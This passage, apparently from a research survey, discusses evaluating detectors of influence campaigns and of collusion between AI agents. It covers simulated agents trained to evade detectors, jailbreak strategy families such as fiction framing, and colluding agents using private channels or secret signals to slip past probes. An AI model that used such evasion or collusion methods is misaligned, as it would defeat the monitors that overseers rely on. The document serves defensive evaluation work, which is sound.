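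Tian and Rizoiu attribute this to the campaigns in the archive, many of which were retweeting quickly and emotionally when Twitter caught them. A detector trained on those campaigns learns to flag that behavior. Fast, emotional retweeting also attracts reactions, so an agent rewarded for engagement learns to do it and becomes more like the detector's training examples. As the agents trained, the fixed detector's performance rose from 0.73 to 0.92.

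One of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. The agent with the engagement start adopted the habit most clearly, retweeting about once a minute, compared with about every ten minutes for the clone. It gained 45 predicted reactions per post, and its survival rose by 2 points instead of falling. The survival measure may be partly responsible, because accounts that the detector passes as innocent drop out of the calculation. Tian and Rizoiu warn that this makes survival a biased estimate of how often agents escape.

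Attackers who want attention but also care about being caught fare better. Agents with the evasion start gained 32 points of survival when evasion was their only goal, and still gained 29 when they pursued both evasion and engagement. The combined goal also brought them about 11 more predicted reactions per post. In the other two pairs of games, adding engagement reduced survival by 12 points. A provider can't rely on an operator's need for reach to expose a campaign, although that need may help expose careless operators. A model predicted the reactions in all these games, so real audiences might reward different behaviour.

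### Whether a fixed test ranks detectors correctly

A buyer choosing between detectors may not need to know how many campaigns each will catch if a fixed test ranks them correctly. The scores for six published detectors and two that Tian and Rizoiu trained on archives alone can be used to check whether it does. The first column of scores gives F1 on new accounts from campaigns the detector had seen, and the last gives F1 against the agents with the evasion start, the hardest of the three kinds for most detectors.

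| Detector | Familiar campaigns | Unseen actor | Evasion-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Archives, 1 campaign | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Archives, 12 campaigns | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Fused similarity networks | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| MetaTroll | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| BERT (text only) | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Propagation RNN (spread of posts) | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
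| Random forest (account statistics) | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the detectors in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For the six published detectors, the rank correlation between the test on familiar campaigns and the test on evasion-start agents is about 0.93. Tian and Rizoiu call the familiar-campaign ranking "a weak guide", but their example is that BERT and the propagation network swap places, and those two scored only 0.02 apart on familiar campaigns.

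Their own one-campaign detector supports their warning much better. It came second on familiar campaigns, with 0.91, and last against the agents, with 0.19. Adding it to the six lowers the correlation to 0.41, and adding the 12-campaign detector as well lowers it to 0.30. A detector can evidently score well on familiar campaigns by learning habits specific to those campaigns.

Scores on unseen actors are a far better guide to how detectors rank against evasion-start agents. Across all eight detectors, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.98, with only one neighbouring pair out of order. On this evidence, an evaluator who can't run an adaptive test should at least hold out whole actors. But the evidence comes from one set of simulated agents and eight detectors, none of which had trained against adaptive opponents. The ranking did change for a detector trained against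 evasion-start agents, which scored below IOHunter on unseen actors (0.67 against 0.79) but above it on those agents (0.69 against 0.60).

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't predict how far scores fall. The fused networks scored 0.11 lower against evasion-start agents than against unseen actors, while the 12-campaign detector scored 0.34 lower.

Some of the F1 scores are also hard to reconcile with the reported error rates. The 12-campaign detector missed 43% of adaptive accounts and wrongly flagged 12% of innocent ones, which would give a macro F1 of about 0.72 on a balanced test. But it scored 0.47, 0.65 and 0.28 against the three kinds of agent. A score of 0.28 is possible only if the detector flags at least 22% of innocent accounts, and the one-campaign detector's score of 0.19 is possible only if it flags at least 53%. The error rates and F1 scores presumably come from different accounts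 or thresholds, but Tian and Rizoiu don't explain the difference. The order of the detectors may still be right, but the exact scores need confirmation.

### Measuring how far a new group is from the training data

An evaluator who can't test a detector on every new group of accounts needs some way to choose. Tian and Rizoiu propose a behavioural distance that needs no labels, only the accounts' posting histories. They train a model to imitate each group, show the models the same situations and compare what each would do next:

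*d*(*A*, *B*) = average of (emotion difference + post-type difference + timing difference)

The first two terms use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The timing term is an earth mover's distance on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold change in waiting time counts as 1. Differences in timing can easily outweigh the other two terms. Suppose that two groups differ by 0.10 in emotion and 0.05 in post type, and that one always waits three times as long as the other. The timing term is then log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48, out of a total of 0.63.

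Across 18 pairs of training and test groups, greater distance was moderately correlated with lower F1 (rank correlation −0.58). The relationship is probably less certain than it would be with 18 independent pairs, because the same groups appear in several pairs. Chinese accounts fit the general pattern. They were at a distance of 0.69 from the accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) and 0.95 from those of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Detectors trained on the two Russian groups had F1 scores of only 0.55 and 0.59 on the Chinese accounts.

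The GRU accounts are a counterexample. They were the closest group to the IRA, at a distance of 0.42, and a detector trained on the IRA scored a fairly good 0.72 on them. But with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector trained on 12 archived campaigns found only 42% of the GRU accounts, compared with 76 to 93% of the accounts in the three other archives that Tian and Rizoiu examined this way. Training against simulated agents raised the GRU figure to 73%.

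The GRU accounts posted mostly through Twitter's own website and app instead of scheduling tools, and only 14% of their tweets were retweets, compared with 38% in the largest IRA archive. The distance combines average differences in three kinds of behaviour, but a detector may depend on one habit that the new group lacks. The GRU archive has only 51 accounts, so the 95% interval for a recall of 42% is roughly 29% to 56%.

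The distance therefore helps an evaluator decide which groups to test first, but a small distance is no reason to skip a test. The evaluator could spend most of the budget on the most distant groups and the rest on a few close ones chosen at random.

### Accounts that plan together

IO-AI's biggest gap for judging a group-level detector is that the game is played one account at a time. No operator decides that one account should post while another stays silent, or divides a message among several accounts. The two published detectors that compare accounts, IOHunter and the fused networks, scored best of the six against evasion-start agents. But those agents had learned to evade detectors that judge accounts individually, so their training didn't reward them for looking different from one another.

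Tian and Rizoiu also limited the data to campaigns with at least 60% English posts. The last campaign became public in February 2021, so operators who use current language models may start from habits that none of the clones has.

Other simulations include joint planning. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10 operators and 40 ordinary users, all played by the same language model, on an imitation of Twitter for 50 rounds. The operators had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version they knew only the goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they reviewed their results every five rounds and agreed on a strategy.

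| Measure | Goal only | Know teammates | Plan together | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Density of links among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Telling the operators who their teammates were affected them nearly as much as letting them plan together. Orlando and colleagues conclude that coordination can emerge without explicit guidance. According to their appendix, however, the prompt naming the teammates also included "explicit instructions for coordination", so some of the effect may come from those instructions.

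For a detector, the comparison with ordinary users matters more. Even operators who didn't know one another reposted the same things more than twice as much as ordinary users did. A detector that looks for shared reposts might therefore catch all three versions, but Orlando and colleagues didn't test one. Their operators also had no reason to hide. With only ten operators, the network couldn't become much denser, and three runs per version are too few to measure small differences.

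An evaluator could combine the two designs by giving a team of agents a shared reward for reaching its audience without being flagged as a group. The agents could then learn to take turns or to avoid reposting one another. Comparing teams whose agents learn alone, know their teammates or plan together would show how much joint planning lowers the detector's recall. The simulation would also need groups that coordinate legitimately.

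### Scoring a detector over several rounds

A simulated attack produces a score after every round, and evaluators may want to summarise them. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes two measures for detectors of agents that collude through hidden messages. One is the average AUC over the rounds in which the attacker adapts. The other is the adaptation half-life, the round at which the AUC has fallen halfway from its original value to 0.5, the score for guessing. Ghanem describes the results in the paper as "illustrative placeholders", so they are no evidence about how any detector performs. These figures are also invented:

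| Detector | Fixed test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average of rounds 1–4 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 2 rounds |
| B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | Not reached |

Detector A scores higher than B on the fixed test but lower in every later round, by a wide margin in all but the first. A's half-life is two rounds because its AUC is 0.70 after the second, below the halfway point of 0.725. If attackers are likely to keep trying, B is the better choice.

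Both measures depend on what happens in a round. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts per round will give any detector a shorter half-life than one who makes ten, so scores from different studies aren't comparable unless they allow the same number of attempts per round. The half-life can also make a weak detector look good, because a detector whose AUC starts at 0.60 and stays there never reaches its half-life. The evaluator should therefore publish the score for every round alongside the summary, as well as recall at the false-positive rate the provider intends to use.

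A curve from one attacker also has the weakness that Tava found, because later rounds may repeat only a narrow set of attacks. It is safer to run the rounds separately for attackers with different starting points and goals, and to report the worst curve as well as the average.

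## Measuring whether the red team tried different strategies

Thousands of attacks may use only a few strategies. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a security team that tested language models with about 15,000 attack prompts, which software had generated from 808 starting prompts and eight strategies. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained one attacker solely to succeed against a language model. About 92% of its 1,024 attacks worked, but software that groups texts by meaning found only about three clusters among the successful ones. If all the attacks exploit the same weakness, one repair may stop them all, and a detector's recall on them reveals little about its other weaknesses.

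### Different wording, same strategy

Attacks can look varied without differing in strategy. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined a public collection in which all the prompts of one attack type made the same underlying request and differed mainly in their endings. The study rebuilt the prompts for that attack type with 850 different requests. The new set better tests whether a detector works on new topics, but all 850 prompts still use the same method of attack.

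Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model in three runs and sorted its successful attacks into seven families. In one run, a single family, requests framed as fiction or as hypothetical questions, made up 79 to 85% of the successes in each of the last four training updates. Only 21% of the attacks in the final check counted as near-copies, so a search for duplicates would have missed most of the repetition. The family labels are rough because software assigned each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions and no person checked the result.

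### Sorting attacks by the part they defeat

A useful first step is to sort successful attacks on a group-level detector by which part of the detector failed. Two attacks that look unrelated may both work because the detector didn't link the accounts, and better linking might stop both.

| Part | What went wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Harmful actions got ordinary scores | Replace the scores with an expert's ratings |
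| Linking | The detector didn't connect the accounts | Give it the true list of accounts |
| Pooling | The detector linked the accounts but lost or diluted the evidence | Let it keep and add up everything the group did |
| Review | The reviewer dismissed a suspicious group | Have an expert read the same material |

The evaluator replays each recorded attack, replacing one part of the detector at a time with a correct version. If correct linking alone lets the detector catch the attack, the label is "linking". The detector catches some attacks only after two replacements and others after either of two, so the labellers need a written rule for such cases. They can then divide the attacks under each label into finer families according to how the attack defeated that part. The four families in the red-team exercise by Brown and colleagues describe tactics, but they fit this scheme fairly well.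 Planting false evidence, for example, targets the review.

Two people should label the attacks independently. Suppose each of them sorts 40 attacks and assigns 34 to linking and two to each of the other parts. They give the same label to 36 attacks, or 90%. That sounds excellent, but two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree 0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 73% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

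κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73) = 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, each person placed six attacks outside the linking family, and they agreed on only four of those. Labels for rare families are therefore the least certain, although these families matter most for the measures below. The labellers can settle their disagreements with a third person's help, but the evaluator should also report the results under each person's original labels.

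### The effective number of families

A red team with 34 attacks on linking and two on each other part has tried four families, but mostly one. The effective number of families takes this into account. If family *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the attacks, the effective number is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

If four families have shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is about 0.59 and the effective number of families is about 1.8. The effective number would be 4 if the families were equal in size.

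The measure, calculated from Tava's figures, is about 2 at the end of the run dominated by fiction and hypotheticals, and about 4 at the end of another run with the same training method. The first attempt at a request succeeded 73% of the time in the narrower run and 81% in the more varied one, so the success rates don't show the difference in variety. Pooling all three runs gives about 3, which would hide how narrow one of them became.

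The effective number depends heavily on how finely the labellers divide the attacks. If they split the 85% family into 17 equal ones, the number rises from 1.8 to 20 even though the attacks are the same. The evaluator should fix the labelling rules before counting and compare only red teams labelled under the same rules. Calculating the number for successful attacks alone also helps, because a team may have tried many ideas and succeeded with only one.

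### Estimating what the team has missed

The effective number describes only the attacks in the log. To estimate how much is missing from it, an evaluator can borrow a method that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of families that appear exactly once:

share of attacks from unseen families ≈ families seen once/number of attacks

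Suppose the labellers divide 40 attacks into ten fine-grained families, and six of the families contain only one attack each. If the team carried on in the same way, the estimated chance that its next attack would belong to a family it hadn't tried is 6/40, or 15%. We can't infer from this estimate how many untried families exist.

*STADS* (2018) applies this method to software testing, where a program tries random inputs and each new kind of behaviour counts as a species. It cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1 divided by the number of samples. With 40 attacks, the typical error could be as large as 16 percentage points. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no input has exposed a bug, the same estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will.

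The estimate assumes that every attempt is a random draw from the same fixed mix of families. Random software tests can come close to meeting this assumption, but adaptive attackers don't. Suppose the team tries each of its six one-off ideas a second time. It now has 46 attacks and no family with only one attack, so the estimate drops from 15% to 0%, although the team has found nothing new. The estimate can also be far too low if the search changes direction. A team that has worked only on wording may have seen every wording trick several times. If someone then starts varying the timing of the accounts, nearly every attack may belong to a new family.

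An evaluator can test the assumption with a forecast. If the estimate after 40 attacks is 15%, about three of the next 20 should belong to families absent from the first 40. If nine do, the team has probably changed how it searches. Even a correct forecast applies only to this team and its current methods.

### Leaving out a whole family

An evaluator can approximate a test on an unknown family of attacks by treating a known family as if it were new. In a leave-one-family-out test, the evaluator removes every attack in one family from the data used to train the detector, tune it, and set its threshold. The evaluator then rebuilds the detector, measures its recall on the removed family at the usual false-positive rate, and repeats this for each family.

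Removing a family also shrinks the training data, so the evaluator needs to compare the result with that of detectors trained on the same amount of data. Suppose a test set has 100 campaigns, 25 in each of four families. The evaluator can divide the campaigns at random into four groups of 25 and leave out each group in turn. If recall on one family's campaigns is 85% when random groups are left out and 40% when the whole family is left out, the 45-point gap comes from the detector not having seen that family, since the detectors trained on 75 campaigns in both cases.

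In *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test on automated Twitter accounts, using a classifier that judges one account at a time. They took 500 accounts from each family, left one family out of the training data, and then added a few of its accounts back. The table shows recall on the family's remaining accounts.

| Left-out family | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
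|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweeters of an Italian politician | 1% | 72% | 95% | 98% |
| Spammers of scam links | 2% | 11% | 49% | 82% |
| Spammers of job offers | 4% | 85% | 97% | 100% |
| Accounts caught by decoy profiles | 80% | 80% | 81% | 84% |
| Accounts that post once in a burst | 97% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Average of 13 families | 58% | 75% | 83% | 92% |

An evaluator who saw only the average of 58% would not know that the classifier missed almost everything in three of the families. The table also shows how quickly a provider could recover after discovering a new family. Eight examples were enough to catch most of the retweeters and job spammers, but not the scam spammers.

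Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar problem in detectors of malicious prompts by leaving whole datasets out of the training data. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 when the prompts were divided randomly, but 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. Across detectors built on four language models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. Fomin attributes it to detectors learning to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector that recognised one of them could classify its prompts correctly. But those datasets can't explain the whole gap, because a gap of 12.5 points in accuracy remained on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

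A detector can also pass such a test easily. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average recall of 99.98% on left-out families, with no false positives. All four families try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so the detector may have learned something that every such attack needs. The four families may also be variants of one strategy, or the attack prompts may differ from the harmless ones in some irrelevant way. Sorting the attacks by the part of the detector they are meant to defeat would help distinguish these explanations.

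### Training attackers to differ

Rivas and Piplai (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, rewarded a group of simulated attackers for behaving differently from one another. Their target was a classifier that labels network traffic as harmful or harmless, trained on a public collection called CICIDS-2017. Each packet of traffic was a list of 1,825 numbers, which an attacker could change within set limits. An attacker earned a reward for getting harmful packets past the classifier, minus a penalty for large changes, plus a diversity reward:

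cos(its past changes, its latest change) − average of cos(its past changes, another attacker's past changes)

The cosine is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The first term encourages an attacker to stick to its own style, and the second discourages it from copying the others. The attackers took turns, and the defender retrained the classifier after each one.

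| Attacker | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 98% |
| Second | 35% | 92% |
| Third | 7% | 88% |
| Fourth | 4% | 92% |

Rivas and Piplai conclude that each distinct strategy exposed new weaknesses that retraining hadn't fixed. But they didn't run the experiment without the diversity reward, and another of their results suggests variety may not be the cause. When one attacker took three turns in a row, accuracy fell to 89%, 32% and 5%, almost the same pattern as with three different attackers.

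The use of accuracy as the measure may explain part of this. If an attacker hides every harmful packet, accuracy falls to the share of harmless packets, so it will be very low in a round with mostly harmful traffic. In the third round, accuracy was about 7.4% under three different limits on the size of the changes, which suggests that the traffic mix largely determined it. Reporting recall and changing the order of the attackers would make the effect of variety much clearer.

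### Quality-diversity search

Another approach, quality-diversity search, looks for the best attack of each kind instead of the best overall. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) introduced it to the testing of language models. The method uses a grid of features such as the type of harm and the style of attack, much like the sampling grid for campaigns. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), each step rewrites a stored prompt to fit another cell. A language model then compares the new prompt with the one already in that cell, and the better one stays.

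Later methods changed how the search works. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original for keeping only one prompt per cell. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained four attacking models to specialise in different parts of a grid of 154 cells, made from 14 types of harm and 11 styles. They argue that a large distance between two texts doesn't guarantee different strategies, so they reward attacks for matching a requested cell. However, a language model labels each prompt's style, and those labels affect both the reward and the final count of filled cells. The attackers could therefore learn to produce prompts that get different labels but work the same way. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by the similarity of their text instead of using a grid. This may reveal types nobody listed in advance,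 but it relies on the kind of distance that Wang and colleagues distrust.

For a group-level detector, each cell could represent a combination of the part of the detector an attack defeats and the number of accounts it uses. The search would then have to keep looking for attacks on pooling and review even after it had found an easy way to defeat linking.

Training on varied attacks seems to help against unfamiliar ones. *CHASE* (2026) trained two copies of a model with the same method, one on attacks from a single known technique and the other on a broader set that a learning attacker had found. The first copy reduced attack success by 28.6% on average and the second by 43.2%. The difference was largest on attacks unlike the single technique.

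Kwon and colleagues trained a model to refuse the attacks from one method and then attacked it with other methods. The GFN method samples attacks in proportion to how well they work, and Stable-GFN is the researchers' improved version of it. The table shows how varied each method's attacks were and how well Stable-GFN's attacks worked after the model was trained to refuse.

| Source of training attacks | Clusters of successful attacks | Stable-GFN's success afterwards |
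|---|---|---|
| GFN | 18 | 23% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 83% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 56% |
| Stable-GFN | 134 | 0.8% |

The model trained on the most varied attacks also resisted the eight other attack methods, none of which succeeded more than 0.6% of the time. But the number of clusters would have been a poor way to rank the other three sources of training attacks. GFN's attacks formed the fewest clusters, yet training on them protected better against Stable-GFN than training on attacks from Rainbow Teaming or Jailbreak-R1, perhaps because GFN and Stable-GFN produce similar attacks.

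These experiments measure how well varied training protects a model, not how well a varied test predicts its future recall. To measure the latter, an evaluator could assemble a narrow and a varied test set of equal size, record the detector's recall on each, and then measure its recall against a new red team. The better test set is the one that gives the closer estimate of recall against the new team.

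### Different people and plausible attacks

A red team can also try more varied strategies if its members have different backgrounds. A fraud investigator may know how people obtain and manage many accounts, while a machine-learning engineer is more likely to look for errors in the scoring. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the participants together did better than the best individual. This may be because different people found different weaknesses, but a group also makes more attempts than one person.

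If everyone shares ideas from the start, the first success may set the direction for the whole team. The evaluator could have the members work separately for the first week or two and record who found each family. Suppose one group finds eight families and another finds six, three of which the first group also found. The second group has added three. If the first group had also found the other three, the second group's different background would have made little difference, at least for this detector.

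Changing the target may also help. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks discovered against one model didn't always work on others, and they took this as a sign that their attacker had found diverse strategies. But the attacker may instead have adjusted one strategy to suit each model, so these attacks still need labelling.

Varied attacks can be useful even if no real attacker would use them, although a common objection is that such variety is worthless. Rivas and Piplai's attackers, for instance, changed the numbers that describe a packet, and some of the results might not correspond to traffic that anyone could send. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) studied text classification, botnet detection and malware detection, and found that training on unrealistic attacks that take little compute to generate can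 protect a model against realistic ones, but only under specific conditions.

Requiring attacks to be plausible can even increase their variety. When Kwon and colleagues trained their attackers without restricting the text, the attackers learned to write gibberish because the classifier that judged success scored it too highly. These attackers found no successful attacks. With a rule that excluded unreadable text, one version found 108 clusters of successful attacks.

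For a group-level detector, a family of attacks should count towards the main result only if at least one of them reaches the goal within the attacker budget. Someone who has investigated real campaigns can then judge whether an attacker would have a reason to choose that family over a cheaper method. The evaluator should list the rejected families separately, with their estimated costs, in case they become cheaper.

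## Keeping a detector from being tuned to known campaigns

Developers normally improve a detector by looking at the campaigns it missed, changing the detector and running the test again. After enough rounds, even honest developers can get a higher score because the detector fits those particular campaigns, although it is no better at catching new ones.

### Goodhart's law in campaign detection

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart proposed what is now called Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. The examples in this table are invented.

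| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also selects for luck | A provider tests twenty detectors and buys the luckiest one |
| Extremal | The measure and the goal stop moving together at extreme values | Raising recall on the archive from 60% to 85% also helps with new campaigns, but the detector gets from 85% to 99% by memorising the archive |
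| Causal | Somebody changes the measure without affecting the goal | Most known campaigns used one scheduling tool, so a provider blocks it. The operators post by hand and the harm continues |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals exploits the measure | Attackers learn that a detector looks for shared links, so they stop sharing links |

The adversarial variant includes badly designed rewards. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A provider that pays its red team for every successful attack may likewise get hundreds of copies of one attack.

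*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant of Goodhart's law as probably the easiest to handle, because statistics can correct for luck. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the measure and the goal may break suddenly.

The harm from selecting detectors by test score depends on how far the score can be from true performance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that very large gaps between measure and goal, if they are common enough, make the strong form more likely. Suppose nineteen detectors have test scores within a few points of their true recall, but a twentieth relies on a shortcut that gives it 99% on the test and 30% on new campaigns. A buyer who picks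 the highest score will almost certainly get the twentieth.

### Picking the luckiest of twenty detectors

Luck alone can produce an impressive winner. Suppose a provider tests twenty detectors on the same 50 campaigns, and all of them have a true recall of 0.70. Each score has a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/50), or 0.065. If the detectors' errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

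expected best score = 0.70 + 1.87 × 0.065 = 0.82

The winner's recall on new campaigns will be about 0.70 again. The provider might blame this 12-point drop on attackers adapting, even though none of them had changed anything.

The twenty detectors could also be twenty versions of one detector, with different thresholds or training runs. With a hundred versions, the expected best score rises to 0.86.

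Real detectors' errors are rarely independent. Some campaigns are hard for every detector, and because all twenty detectors face the same 50 campaigns, their scores rise or fall together when the set is unusually easy or hard. Detectors with the same training data also tend to miss the same campaigns. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, luck adds only 1.87 × 0.065 × √(1 − ρ) to the highest score on average.

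| Correlation between scores | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, all twenty scores can be too high together if the 50 campaigns happen to be easy. This shared error has a standard deviation of 0.058.

If the detectors really differ, choosing the one with the highest score is still worthwhile. Suppose their true recalls vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their errors are independent. The highest-scoring detector will score about 0.85 on average, and its true recall will be about 0.76. That is better than the 0.70 expected from a random choice, but the provider should expect only about 37% of the detector's apparent lead over the average to be real.

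### What repeated testing reveals

Many developers keep a held-out set of campaigns, which they use to check the detector but not to train it. The first check gives a fair estimate of recall on similar campaigns. If developers then use each result to decide what to try next, information about the held-out campaigns gradually enters the detector.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. A simulated analyst chose variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined them in a simple classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier was right on over 63% of the held-out examples, although its true accuracy could not exceed 50%. Chance correlations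 of about 0.015 per variable are enough to produce this result when 500 variables are combined. A developer who keeps every small change that raises held-out recall is doing much the same thing.

Statisticians can correct for a long list of tests if the list is fixed in advance. To estimate the recall of 100 detectors to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all the estimates at once, a standard bound requires about 1,660 independent campaigns. For 1,000 detectors, it requires only about 2,120. This correction doesn't work when each result influences the next detector. As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, it would then have to cover every analysis the developers might have run if earlier results had been different. Using fresh campaigns for each detector avoids the problem, but testing ten times as many detectors then takes ten times as many campaigns.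 *The Generic Holdout* gives a similar rule for naive reuse: the number of queries a held-out set can support grows only in proportion to its size.

As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a program that controls access to the held-out set. When developers submit a detector, the program compares the detector's recall on the training campaigns with its recall on the held-out ones. If the difference is below a threshold, the program returns the training figure, which the developers already know. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold. Once the budget runs out, it answers no more queries.

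With a threshold of 4 percentage points, and ignoring noise, Thresholdout returns 92% for a detector that catches 92% of training campaigns and 90% of held-out ones. For a detector that catches 97% and 85%, it returns 85% and uses up one unit of the budget. Developers therefore learn about the held-out set only when they have overfitted to the training set. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data.

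Most collections of campaigns are too small for the method's guarantee. The formula requires about 760 campaigns, multiplied by a constant that Dwork and colleagues don't specify, to answer 100 queries within 10 points of the truth with a 5% chance of failure and a budget of one. Twitter's archive has about 141 datasets. The guarantee also assumes that every campaign is an independent draw from the same source, so it wouldn't cover next year's attackers or several campaigns by the same actor.

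The general idea is still useful for small sets. Dwork and colleagues describe another method that returns only yes or no and stops after a certain number of failures. If developers ask 20 questions and the test stops at the second failure, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible sequences of answers, so the answers can have led the developers to at most 211 detectors. If the test instead gave exact scores on 50 campaigns, each question would have 51 possible answers.

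### Collusion detectors in unfamiliar environments

A detector can also learn how the test was built, and held-out examples built the same way won't reveal this. Some of the clearest evidence comes from detectors of collusion between AI agents. These detectors use probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes text). A probe scores each agent, and the detector combines the scores.

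In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for testing whether collusion detectors work in new environments. They trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which sometimes had instructions to collude and a private channel for planning. The 50 committee scenarios covered 17 fields, such as medicine and finance. They tested the probes on an unfamiliar field by leaving that field out of the training data. They then tested committee-trained probes in other environments without retraining them.

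| Test | Result of the best method |
|---|---|
| Committees in a new field | AUC of 1.00 |
| Blackjack, with secret signals between two players | AUC of 0.99–1.00 |
| Six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews | 38% recall at 1% false positives, for one of the models |
| Collusion without an instruction | AUC of 0.73 |

In the last test, two agents had to review each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough of it for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway. Two of the five detection methods had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have used poor judgement rather than colluded deliberately, so the test isn't a clean measure of how well the methods detect either behaviour.

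The table also contains a selection effect, because the best of the five methods differed between models and environments, and a provider wouldn't know in advance which one to use. The 38% figure is also uncertain because the six other tasks included only 36 honest runs, so a false-positive rate of 1% in practice meant no false alarms. Zero false alarms in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%.

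### Three pitfalls in testing collusion detectors

In NARCBench, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested for this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. Their benchmark has 2,500 committee and 1,476 code-review discussions. They identify three pitfalls and a control for each.

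| Pitfall | Evidence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The detector sees the outcome | A rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option had an AUC of 0.99 after the vote and caught nothing before it | Score before the vote and include failed attempts |
| The detector recognises the instruction | The NARCBench probe couldn't tell colluders from refusers (AUC of 0.46) | Add refusers, then test again with the instruction removed |
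| The public text contains little evidence | In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote | Measure how much a reader of the public text could catch before comparing it with a probe |

Language models that read the discussions and judged whether agents were colluding also did better when they saw the outcome, with an AUC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Only 412 of the 1,000 committee attempts succeeded, so a test limited to successful collusion would also have left out most attempts.

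A second published detector, AcMAS, had the same problem with instructions. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it because its code wasn't public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents coordinating honestly.

They then trained a new probe with refusers and honest coordinators among the innocent examples. It caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a false-positive rate of 1%, and separated colluders from refusers with an AUC of 1.00. But when they removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model was processing, the AUC fell to 0.61. In three further tests, on code review and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The probe had evidently relied mostly on the instruction, or on the extra sentence telling refusers that they had decided not to take part.

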